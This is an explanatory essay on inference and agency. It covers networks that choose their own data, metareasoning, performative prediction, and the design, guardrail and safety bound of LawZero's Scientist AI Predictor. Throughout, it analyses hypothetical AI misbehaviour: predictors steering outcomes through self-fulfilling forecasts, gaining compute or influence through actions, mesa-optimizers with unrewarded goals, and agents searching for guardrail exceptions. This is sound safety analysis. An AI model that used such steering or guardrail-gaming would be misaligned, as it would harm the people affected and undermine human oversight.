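*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026) separates two such additions mathematically. One turns ordinary inference into a choice of policy, and the other favours actions expected to yield information. Without either, the program computes marginal probabilities under a model that includes the preferences. In three small grid worlds, a planner with both additions outperformed versions that lacked either one.

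### Choosing what to observe

A system can seek information even if its only goal is an accurate answer. In the drawer example, after three heads, the probability that the coin was the loaded one was 0.39. Suppose the person can do one more test before answering and must decide whether it is better to toss the coin again or hold a magnet to it. The magnet reacts to the loaded coin 80% of the time and never to a fair one.

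Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum_h P(h) \log_2 P(h)$, which for two hypotheses is 1 bit when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain of a test $x$ is the average amount by which its result $y$ will reduce the entropy of the unknown quantity $\theta$:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y \mid x)}\big[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid x, y)]\,\big]$$

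The entropy is 0.97 bits before the test. If another toss lands heads, the loaded coin's probability rises to 0.54 and the entropy increases slightly, to almost 1 bit. If it lands tails, the probability falls to 0.11 and the entropy to 0.51 bits. The average entropy after the toss, weighted by the chances of heads and tails, is 0.83 bits, so the toss has an expected gain of 0.14 bits. The same calculation gives 0.61 bits for the magnet, so the magnet is a much better test.

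A program that calculates both figures and picks the magnet is ranking actions by their predicted results. It is searching over actions, even though it scores them only by how uncertain its own answer will be. This adds the premise that the program can choose its data.

Picking the best test one at a time doesn't always produce the best series of tests. For example, reading a coded message or its key alone has an expected gain of zero, although reading both might settle the question. Choosing a good series therefore requires planning several steps ahead. Calculating the expected gain also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a posterior for every possible result of each test.

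### Networks that choose their own data

In *ALINE*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a single transformer both to infer the unknowns and to choose what to measure. It outputs an approximate posterior and the probability of choosing each measurement from a list of candidates. In each training round, a program draws the true values of the unknowns from the prior. The network then picks measurements one at a time, and a simulator supplies the results.

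The two outputs have separate losses. The posterior receives the familiar logarithmic penalty, averaged over all the steps. The choice of measurements is trained by reinforcement learning, and the reward for each one is the improvement it brings in the log probability of the true value:

$$R_t = \ln q(\theta \mid D_t) - \ln q(\theta \mid D_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the network's posterior and $D_t$ the data after $t$ measurements.

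The magnet test has three possible rewards. If the coin is loaded and the magnet reacts, the probability assigned to the truth rises from 0.39 to 1, and the reward is 0.93. If the coin is fair, that probability rises from 0.61 to 0.89, and the reward is 0.38. If the coin is loaded but the magnet fails to react, the reward is −1.23. The average reward, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.43 in natural-log units, or 0.61 bits. With an exact posterior, the average reward equals the expected information gain.

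The network's own posterior determines the reward, but the network cannot earn more simply by becoming overconfident. The reward uses the probability that the posterior assigns to the true value, which is available from the simulator, so confident mistakes lower the reward. Huang and colleagues prove that the policy's objective equals the true information gain minus the average error of the network's posterior, measured as a KL divergence, so it can never exceed the true information gain.

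Another experiment tested whether the network could adapt its measurements to the question. In studies of perception, an observer responds to stimuli of varying strength, and the researcher estimates several properties of the observer. When asked to estimate the threshold of perception, the network chose stimuli close to that threshold. When asked how often the observer guesses or has lapses of attention, it chose very easy or very hard stimuli, because mistakes on easy ones probably come from lapses. It estimated the rates of guesses and lapses clearly better than a standard method that targets all the properties at once. The network's weights were the same in both cases, so changing the question was enough to change the stimuli it chose.

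*JADAI* (Bracher, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2026) uses no separate reward. It trains one network to summarize past measurements, another to choose the next measurement and a third to produce the posterior. All three are trained together on the same loss, the posterior's error summed over the steps. The training program calculates how a slightly different measurement would have changed that error and adjusts the network that chooses measurements accordingly. This calculation requires a simulator whose outputs vary smoothly with the measurement.

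The table compares both systems with random choice and with two earlier networks, DAD and RL-BOED, that choose measurements but need a separate program for inference. The scores are lower bounds on the total information gained, so higher is better. In the first two tasks, a network locates hidden sources by measuring signal strength at points it chooses. In the third, it learns a person's preferences from how they compare baskets of goods that it selects.

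| Method | One source, 30 measurements | Two sources, 10 measurements | Preferences, 10 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.17 | 4.79 | 9.05 |
| DAD | 7.33 | 7.97 | 10.77 |
| RL-BOED | 7.70 | not reported | 14.60 |
| ALINE | 8.91 | not reported | 14.37 |
| JADAI | 9.62 | 6.74 | 14.85 |

JADAI is best in two of the three columns. It does worse than DAD when it has ten measurements to find two sources, but better when it has 20.

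Another of Bracher and colleagues' experiments shows how much the choice of data can matter. Their system had to reconstruct a handwritten digit after seeing six small patches of it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 when it chose the patches, compared with 0.83 for an earlier method. When both received random patches, they scored about the same, between 0.45 and 0.48, so almost all of the system's advantage came from its choice of patches.

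JADAI shows that a system trained only for accuracy can learn to select actions: its only training goal is a good posterior, yet the resulting network chooses measurements well. Unlike JADAI, the drawer network has no influence over its data, which is part of what makes its training consequence-invariant. ALINE and JADAI train on data that depend on their own choices, so their training doesn't meet this condition.

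Neither paper investigates whether the trained network compares measurements internally. In Millidge's terms, both policies are amortized, and most of the comparison may have happened during training.

These networks also learn to produce only very limited effects. The simulator fixes the true values before the first measurement, and no measurement can change them, so the network can become more accurate only by learning more about them. A different setup could remove this safeguard. Suppose a network has to predict a room's temperature at noon, and one of its "measurements" presses a button that displays the current temperature but also sets the thermostat to 20 degrees. Pressing the button would make the prediction more accurate partly by making the room more predictable, and the network would receive the same reward for accuracy whether it had learned about the room or controlled it.

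### Choosing what to compute

A system that can't choose its data may still have to choose which calculations to run. A calculation resembles a measurement in that its result isn't available until the program has run it. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a theory of such choices, known as metareasoning. It treats each possible calculation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the final decision minus the value lost to the delay.

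Suppose a program has ten seconds to give the probability that a statement is true, and its current answer is 0.5, which gives a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. One calculation takes all ten seconds and settles the question half the time. Several others take two seconds each, and each independently has a 20% chance of settling it. A calculation that fails provides no information. The long calculation reduces the expected penalty to 0.35. Five short ones all fail with probability $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so running them reduces the expected penalty to 0.23 and is the better use of the time. With a limit of three seconds, the program could run only one short calculation.

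Planning by inference requires the same kind of choice. Botvinick and Toussaint point out that people have strictly limited capacity for planning and can't evaluate every possible course of action, so they use heuristics to find plans that are good enough. A planner with such limits has to choose which possible futures to evaluate.

This leads to a strong argument that good reasoning requires agency, a conclusion that Demski partly accepted for reasoning under time limits. A reasoner that faces hard and varied questions cannot follow a fixed schedule, because which calculation is useful depends on what earlier ones have found. To allocate its time well, it must predict how each step will affect its later accuracy, and sometimes take a step only to make another possible, such as proving a lemma, writing a small program or saving a result. These steps are means to an end, so the reasoner is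 already planning. On very hard questions, the most useful steps might be to obtain more computing time, a faster machine or new data. For a planner that values accuracy, running a calculation on its own hardware and getting someone to run it elsewhere are two ways to get the same result. Training that rewards accurate answers to hard questions would then favour the ability to pursue goals in general.

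The first half of this argument is convincing. Even a program that decides which branch of a search to extend next is selecting actions by their expected results. Some fixed procedures, such as message passing on a tree, need no such choices, but solving the hard inference problems described earlier efficiently probably does require them. The second half assumes that a program that chooses steps in a calculation will also choose actions in the world.

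### Keeping the choices inside the calculation

One reply is that a designer can confine the choices to internal steps, scored only by the accuracy of the present answer. The program receives a fixed amount of computing time and a fixed list of operations, such as scoring another hypothesis, passing another message or extending another branch. It erases its working notes after each answer. Within these limits, its planning of the calculation can be as sophisticated as possible. It may well be an optimizer by the 2019 definition, and its candidates are actions, but those actions change only its own internal state. Choosing better steps makes the answer more accurate or quicker to compute, but doesn't let the program affect anything beyond the query.

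This arrangement depends on keeping computation separate from action. The two were not separate in the Sokoban network, which could compute only while the game continued and gained computing time by walking in circles. The circles were harmless, but a reasoner that could take more consequential actions could use those to gain time too.

Confinement can also fail if the list of operations includes tools. Running code on a connected computer or sending someone a question provides information, but it also changes something outside the calculation. A program that chooses such steps by their expected effect on accuracy is in the same position as the network with the thermostat button. A safe predictor therefore needs rules about tool use, even if accuracy is the only goal anyone has given it.

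Scoring more than the present answer would have a similar effect. Suppose a program keeps its notes between questions and its training rewards average accuracy over a thousand questions. An hour spent improving its methods on the first question might then help with the other 999. That may be harmless, but the score would also favour persuading users to ask easier questions. Training can also reward interim reports for looking promising, as well as for being accurate, if an operator grants more time whenever a report looks promising.

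A suitable score may not be enough on its own, because a trained network may learn an objective that differs from the one used to train it. A network that has only chosen among internal steps, one question at a time, would behave the same way whether it had learned to make the present answer accurate or to make its answers accurate in the long run. These objectives would lead to different behavior only when an action could improve later answers, just as the maze agent's two possible objectives led to different behavior only when the doors were blue. Limits on what the network can do are more dependable here than a well-chosen score, because they apply whichever objective it has learned.

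A program that can choose only its internal calculations may make better use of the data it has, but it can't collect data that are missing. In the digit experiment, such a program would have to work with whatever patches someone else gave it.

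## A predictor whose answers affect the world

Even a system with no tools and no control over its data can affect the world through people who read its answers and act on them. If many people consulted the same predictor about banks, elections or medicines, and it tended to choose answers for their effects, it would have a good deal of influence, even though each answer might look like an ordinary forecast.

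### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a bank's depositors follow a published forecast of the probability that the bank will fail this month. If the forecast is below 0.5, they leave their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 0.01. If the forecast is 0.5 or higher, many withdraw their savings, and the bank fails with probability 0.7. Either 0.01 or 0.7 would therefore be a correct forecast if published.

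The expected logarithmic penalty is nevertheless lower for 0.01 than for 0.7. When a forecast equals the true probability $p$, the expected penalty is $-p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is about 0.056 for 0.01 and 0.611 for 0.7. If a company publishes forecasts from several versions of a network and keeps the version with the lowest penalty, it will keep one that publishes 0.01, even though the others were just as accurate.

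In this example the pressure happens to favour the good outcome. But suppose the bank fails with probability 0.3 after a low forecast and 0.99 after a high one. The accurate forecasts are now 0.3 and 0.99, with penalties of 0.611 and 0.056, so the same company would keep the version that ruins the bank. The penalty is lower for whichever outcome is easier to predict. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who wants to forecast his own match correctly, and can do so by predicting that his team will lose and then playing badly.

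Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcomes it produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its influence on outcomes is taken into account. In the first bank example, 0.01 and 0.7 are both stable, but only 0.01 is optimal.

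When a forecast affects the outcome, the forecast with the lowest expected penalty can be inaccurate. Suppose the probability of failure is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the published forecast. The only accurate forecast is 0.5, and its expected penalty is 0.693. Publishing 0.96 raises the true probability to about 0.87, so the forecast is wrong by nine percentage points, but its expected penalty falls to 0.46. Selecting systems for a low penalty would therefore favor those that exaggerate.

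Retraining on observed outcomes doesn't create quite the same pressure. In the first example, if a network starts at 0.6, banks fail 70% of the time, so it moves to 0.7 and stays there. If it starts at 0.4, it moves to 0.01 and stays there. The procedure never compares 0.7 with 0.01. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores the difference through a company's staff, who argue about whether their all-purpose predictor will manipulate people with self-fulfilling prophecies. The story also compares a predictor to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by bringing about an event he has bet on. If a predictor works like such a market, a motive to manipulate could arise in some part of it even if nobody selects the whole predictor for its influence.

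### The Scientist AI Predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed an alternative to AI agents called Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is now trying to build. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system), and aims for a system with plenty of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

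Its central component is the Predictor, a network $Q$ that receives two statements, $x$ and $y$, and returns the probability of $y$ given $x$. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues define its training target as the posterior

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

where $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records and $P_0$ is a broad prior over causal models of the world, for example one that favours models with short descriptions. In principle this is the drawer calculation again, with an enormous collection of causal models in place of the two kinds of coin.

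Much of the training data is text written by people with goals, and a network that learned to continue this text might learn to imitate those goals. The training data therefore separate measurements, proofs and the results of computations from things people said. If a bank's director writes that the bank is sound, the dataset records only that the director wrote it. The Predictor must then treat "the bank is sound" as one possible explanation of the statement, alongside others such as the director's wish to reassure depositors. A user can later ask whether the bank is sound, rather than what a director would say.

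A second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved facts that might bear on a question. If the question is whether a bridge will close next week, it might propose that inspectors have found a crack. Suppose the Predictor gives the crack a probability of 0.2, and gives closure a probability of 0.9 with a crack and 0.05 without one. Averaged over many samples, the answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. Only the Predictor supplies probabilities, so a misleading proposal from the Explainer should delay the answer more than it reduces its accuracy. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the Explainer to an untrusted prover and the Predictor to a trusted verifier.

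The Predictor is also stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query. A surrounding program, the scaffold, controls which answers are released. Before releasing one, it queries the Predictor for the probability of some harmful event $H$ with and without the release. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a chosen threshold $\alpha$. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates that answering carries a 30% chance of harm. If the chance without an answer were 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 3.7, and the scaffold would return "no prediction" for any $\alpha$ up to that value. This guardrail does depend on predicted consequences, but it applies a rule that people have written down and can audit.

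Bengio and colleagues apply the same division to tools. They permit a tool call only if it reduces the approximation error on the current query, its result enters the Predictor purely as information to condition on, and it doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world through its calls. A learned component that picks tool calls should be rewarded for improving the training objective, which measures closeness to the posterior. The network with the thermostat button would then get no reward for steadying the temperature. But a call can still have unrewarded side effects, and they leave the design of a tool-using agent outside the paper.

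### Treating the forecast as an intervention

A predictor that ignores its own influence will be wrong about the bank, but one that accounts for it seems to have an incentive to use that influence. The proposed solution is to ask a separate question about each forecast that might be published. Let $\tilde{Q}$ be the published forecast, and let $\mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q)$ mean that someone sets it to $q$. Setting a forecast differs from observing one. A reader who sees that a careful forecaster has published 0.7 may infer that the bank was already in trouble. If someone has set the number to 0.7, it is not evidence about the bank's past and matters only for what depositors do next.

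In the first bank example, the Predictor should answer 0.01 if the published forecast is set to 0.01 or 0.3, and 0.7 if it is set to 0.7. A forecast is consistent if it survives its own publication:

$$q = Q(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\tilde{Q} = q))$$

Both 0.01 and 0.7 pass. The posterior describes what would follow from each but doesn't rank them, so the scaffold has to select one. Bengio and colleagues allow it to select the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which is 0.01. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and selects the forecast that commits least about the future. In this example, that neutral rule would presumably select 0.7, which is closer to even odds, and the bank would probably fail.

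Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose a dam will burst with probability 0.7 unless the published forecast reaches 0.5, in which case engineers repair it and the probability drops to 0.01. Bengio and colleagues say the scaffold can then pick a forecast that roughly minimizes the mismatch. The mismatch is smallest just under 0.5, at about 0.2, so the scaffold would publish 0.49 and the dam would probably burst. The guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, because withholding it would be just as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is based on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious option.

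The method also requires accurate answers to questions about forecasts that nobody has published. If every past forecast for this bank was low, no record shows what a high one would do. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem.

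### Consequence-invariant training

Publishing the right question doesn't help if training has already taught the Predictor to prefer some outcomes. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this by keeping the effects of the Predictor's answers out of both training and the choice between saved versions. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, also rules out anticipated effects. A system trained to reduce the errors it expects to make after deployment might learn to skew its predictions so that engineers give it more computing power. Developers may add observed consequences to the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

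The 2026 paper also states the idea as a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be a rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor whose answers are those of $Q$ rearranged by $\sigma$. Training is invariant if it treats $Q$ and $\sigma Q$ alike. Invariant training therefore can't favour a predictor for bringing about one of two futures that differ only by such a rearrangement.

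Their example is a random walk along a line of whole numbers. At each step, the forecaster publishes a probability that the walker will go right, and the walker goes right with that probability, limited to between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so the forecaster can steer the walker without losing accuracy. To bring the walker to +10, it could forecast 0.75 whenever the walker is to the left of +10 and 0.25 whenever it is to the right.

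Swapping left and right is a symmetry of this world if the prior also treats the possible forecasts evenly. An invariant predictor must forecast 0.5 at zero, and its push at −5 must be equal and opposite to its push at +5. The steering rule pushes right at both places, so no invariant predictor can follow it. But a rule that steers the walker to zero is symmetrical, so invariance doesn't exclude it. More generally, invariance excludes only rules that break an available symmetry, and Bengio and colleagues don't analyse which symmetries are available.

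They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. They require this symmetry only of the training process, not of the trained network, because an imperfect network can break it by making uneven mistakes. They admit that the formal requirement is hard to certify from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for future work.

### Steering without memory

Pursuing a persistent goal usually takes many coordinated steps, and a predictor that kept private notes between queries could adjust each answer to the effects of earlier ones. A stateless predictor keeps no such notes, which Bengio and colleagues count as an additional safeguard.

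Statelessness prevents strategies that depend on hidden notes, but a fixed rule applied to the situation described in each query could still coordinate the Predictor's answers. In the random walk, the forecaster needs no memory to steer towards +10, because each query contains the walker's current position. Queries in ordinary use would often contain similar information. For example, a manager who acts on one forecast may describe the results when asking for the next. Copies of a network that never communicate can also act together if they all follow the same rule. Bengio and colleagues leave deployments with several interacting Predictors for future work.

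### The 2026 bound

Such a rule might appear although training never rewarded it, because training only tests what a network does on the training queries. The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns this possibility. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, with the guardrail in place, deploying it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with always withholding answers. At any step $t$ of training,

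$$\Pr(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Both factors are defined by grouping all possible predictors into narrow bands with almost the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights come from random initialization. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in each band at initialization, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound is 1 and therefore useless.

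In every band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over bands is also at most this product. The proof is one line of algebra, and the substantive claim is that the product is small.

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that lasting harm takes many errors in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Errors with a common cause aren't independent, and they can make the fraction much larger.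 For example, if one predictor in a million underestimates harm whenever a message flatters the user, then at least $10^{-6}$ of predictors would allow any harm that flattering messages alone can cause.

Bengio makes a similar calculation for Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play follows a winning strategy with probability $10^{-200}$. Yet training routinely produces networks that win at Go, so rarity among random networks isn't much protection once training favors the rare ones. Bengio answers that training on Go rewards winning, whereas training the Predictor never rewards harm.

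The bound therefore depends mostly on $C_{\text{bad}}$. Consequence-invariance removes any direct signal in favour of dangerous predictors, but training could still favour them for some other property, and Bengio and colleagues name capability, coherence and fit to the data as possibilities. The compression argument describes one way this could happen. If short programs that predict well tend to contain a planner with its own objective, a preference for short programs would favour planners without ever rewarding what they do. Depending on where the preference comes from, that would raise $C_{\text{bad}}$ or make $R_{\text{shell}}$ large from the start. The bound doesn't refute this argument, but it identifies the quantities an answer would have to address.

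An appendix splits the bound for a single band $B$ into four parts:

$$\exp\left[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B \Psi_B\right]$$

$K_B(t)$ measures how much the features that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature, reveal about which predictors are dangerous. $K_B^{\mu}$ measures any bias in the random starting weights, and $N_H(B)$ counts the patterns of error that could cause the harm. The last term measures rarity and grows with $d_B$, the number of independent ways in which predictors in the band can differ.

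The rarity term can be enormous. Suppose predictors can err in a million independent directions, of which 100 matter for the harm. Suppose also that a predictor is dangerous only if those 100 contain at least 1% of its total squared error. If errors are spread evenly over all directions, the 100 contain 0.01% on average, and the appendix's formula puts the fraction of predictors that are dangerous below $e^{-18{,}000}$. The other terms would have to run into the thousands to matter. But this result depends on the even spread. If mistakes about harm barely raise the training loss, predictors can make many of them and still have a low loss, and the rarity may disappear. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm. Otherwise, a network could get them wrong with little effect on its loss, as it could with rare, hard puzzles.

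### How to test the assumptions

Researchers can refute a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ more easily than they can confirm it. Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would show that the fraction isn't small, but finding none might only mean that the search was poor.

Estimating the fraction directly is harder because randomly initialized networks are almost never accurate, so random sampling would find too few accurate ones. Bengio and colleagues point to methods from statistical physics for estimating how common rare states are and to a version of the Langevin sampler that works on network weights.

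Studying $C_{\text{bad}}$ requires comparing networks with equal loss. An experimenter could check whether gradients, curvature or the optimizer's internal state predict which of them are dangerous, as judged by some measurable proxy. A strong correlation would mean that training could favour dangerous networks by accident. The random walk would make a simple first test. One could train thousands of small predictors on it, measure the share that steer the walker to one side, and compare it with the share among equally accurate networks found by a sampler. A high share would count against the argument, though a low share in so small a world would be only weak evidence about a large model.

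### Objections and replies

One objection is that training might produce a mesa-optimizer whose objective nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues reply that a harmful plan needs a coordinated pattern of errors, and that such patterns are rare within a band whether the errors come from an inner optimizer or from plain inaccuracy. This is a fair reply as far as the theorem goes, but a mesa-optimizer is the kind of common cause that makes coordinated errors likely to occur together, so there is still reason to doubt the size of the two factors.

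Another objection is that hypotheses can contain agents. A good model of the world includes people and AI systems that lie, and some causal models may explain the whole dataset as the work of a hidden strategist. The reply is that the posterior can describe such an agent without being one, because the agent cannot influence how much weight its hypothesis gets. If the evidence supports a hidden strategist, the posterior should also assign more probability to the harm the strategist would cause, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

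That reply is convincing when the hypothesis predicts the harm. A harder case is a hypothesis that fits every record so far but wrongly predicts safety on one crucial question. With a posterior weight of 0.001, it can shift the answer by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but with a weight of 0.9 it mostly determines the answer, and the Predictor can match the posterior exactly and still mislead. Bengio and colleagues assume that mechanisms that could support a difficult, harmful plan have little weight in a broad prior, and they exclude cases where someone builds the prior or the dataset to produce harm.

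The Predictor might also know things that it doesn't express. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues say they solve it only in part. Because the Explainer must state its hypotheses in ordinary language, people can inspect them and ask the Predictor about each one, but knowledge that is never put into words could escape this check. Bengio and colleagues do show that confident errors become rare with enough computation. For example, the Predictor should hardly ever report a probability above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9. This follows almost directly from an assumption that the Predictor converges on the posterior over the queries people actually ask. In his talk, Bengio concludes that such a system may withhold something but that people can trust its confident claims. When asked which part of the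 programme might prove hardest, he said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the system's unobserved variables would drift away from the words used for them.

Finally, the exact posterior is out of reach, since inference is hard in the worst case and data are finite. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation makes answers less accurate but doesn't create a reward for steering the world. They recommend using safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is large. If the limit for harm is 1% and the Predictor may be off by half a percentage point, the scaffold should approve only actions with an estimated risk below 0.5%. But the error has to be small on the queries that matter, and the guarantee covers only typical ones. An AI agent that needs the guardrail's approval may search for exceptions. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an agent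 that tries 100,000 harmful plans will get about ten approved on average. Bengio said in the same talk that the agents would have to be designed not to exploit the guardrail in this way.

### What the paper doesn't prove

Bengio and colleagues give structural reasons to expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small, but they do not prove that either is small for any particular harm, and they describe the small $R_{\text{shell}}$ as a conjecture. They also do not prove that a real network would approach the posterior or understand statements as people intend them. The paper reports no experiments on a trained Predictor.

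They also have to assume that the guardrail would be good enough if the posterior were perfect. Many small risks can add up. If each release is allowed to raise the log-odds of harm by just under 0.1 and the increases add, 100 releases can multiply the odds by about 22,000, which turns one chance in a million into roughly 2%. The definition of "dangerous" also uses the posterior's estimate of harm, so a predictor can count as safe and still contribute to a disaster to which the posterior assigned a low probability.

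### Criticism from outside

The bound itself seems to have attracted little published criticism since LawZero released the paper in July 2026. *AI Safety* (2026), a September paper on safety assurance, largely endorses the approach but places the Predictor within a wider system of partly independent controls. When an agent proposes a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates the benefits and harms, and other checks supplement its estimate. The added checks would help with errors the theorem does not rule out, provided the checks and the Predictor fail for different reasons. Two checks that each miss one harmful patch in 100 will together miss one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they always miss the same patches.

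An older forum post, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, raises doubts that the 2026 paper doesn't fully remove. Its author argues that nobody can work out causes from passive data without causal assumptions or experiments. A commenter answered that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The Predictor's dataset can also include experiments other people have run, but the Predictor can't order new ones. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this limit and say that when two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over both.

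The post's author also expects laboratories that let their systems explore to stay ahead of those that don't. Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding program can search, run code and gather data under audited rules while the Predictor remains neutral. It is an open question how well this arrangement would compete with an unrestricted agent.

The post's other worry is that an answer can be dangerous even if nobody chose it for its effects. A Scientist AI asked how to cure cancer might describe a plan that involves building an AI agent. The Predictor only gives probabilities, but a user could submit 10,000 plans, ask how likely each is to succeed and carry out the one with the highest probability. The user and the Predictor would together be searching over actions, and the probability of success would leave out any harm that the question didn't mention. The guardrail might refuse some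 of those queries, but the theorem covers only harm caused by the Predictor's errors, and every probability in this search could be correct.
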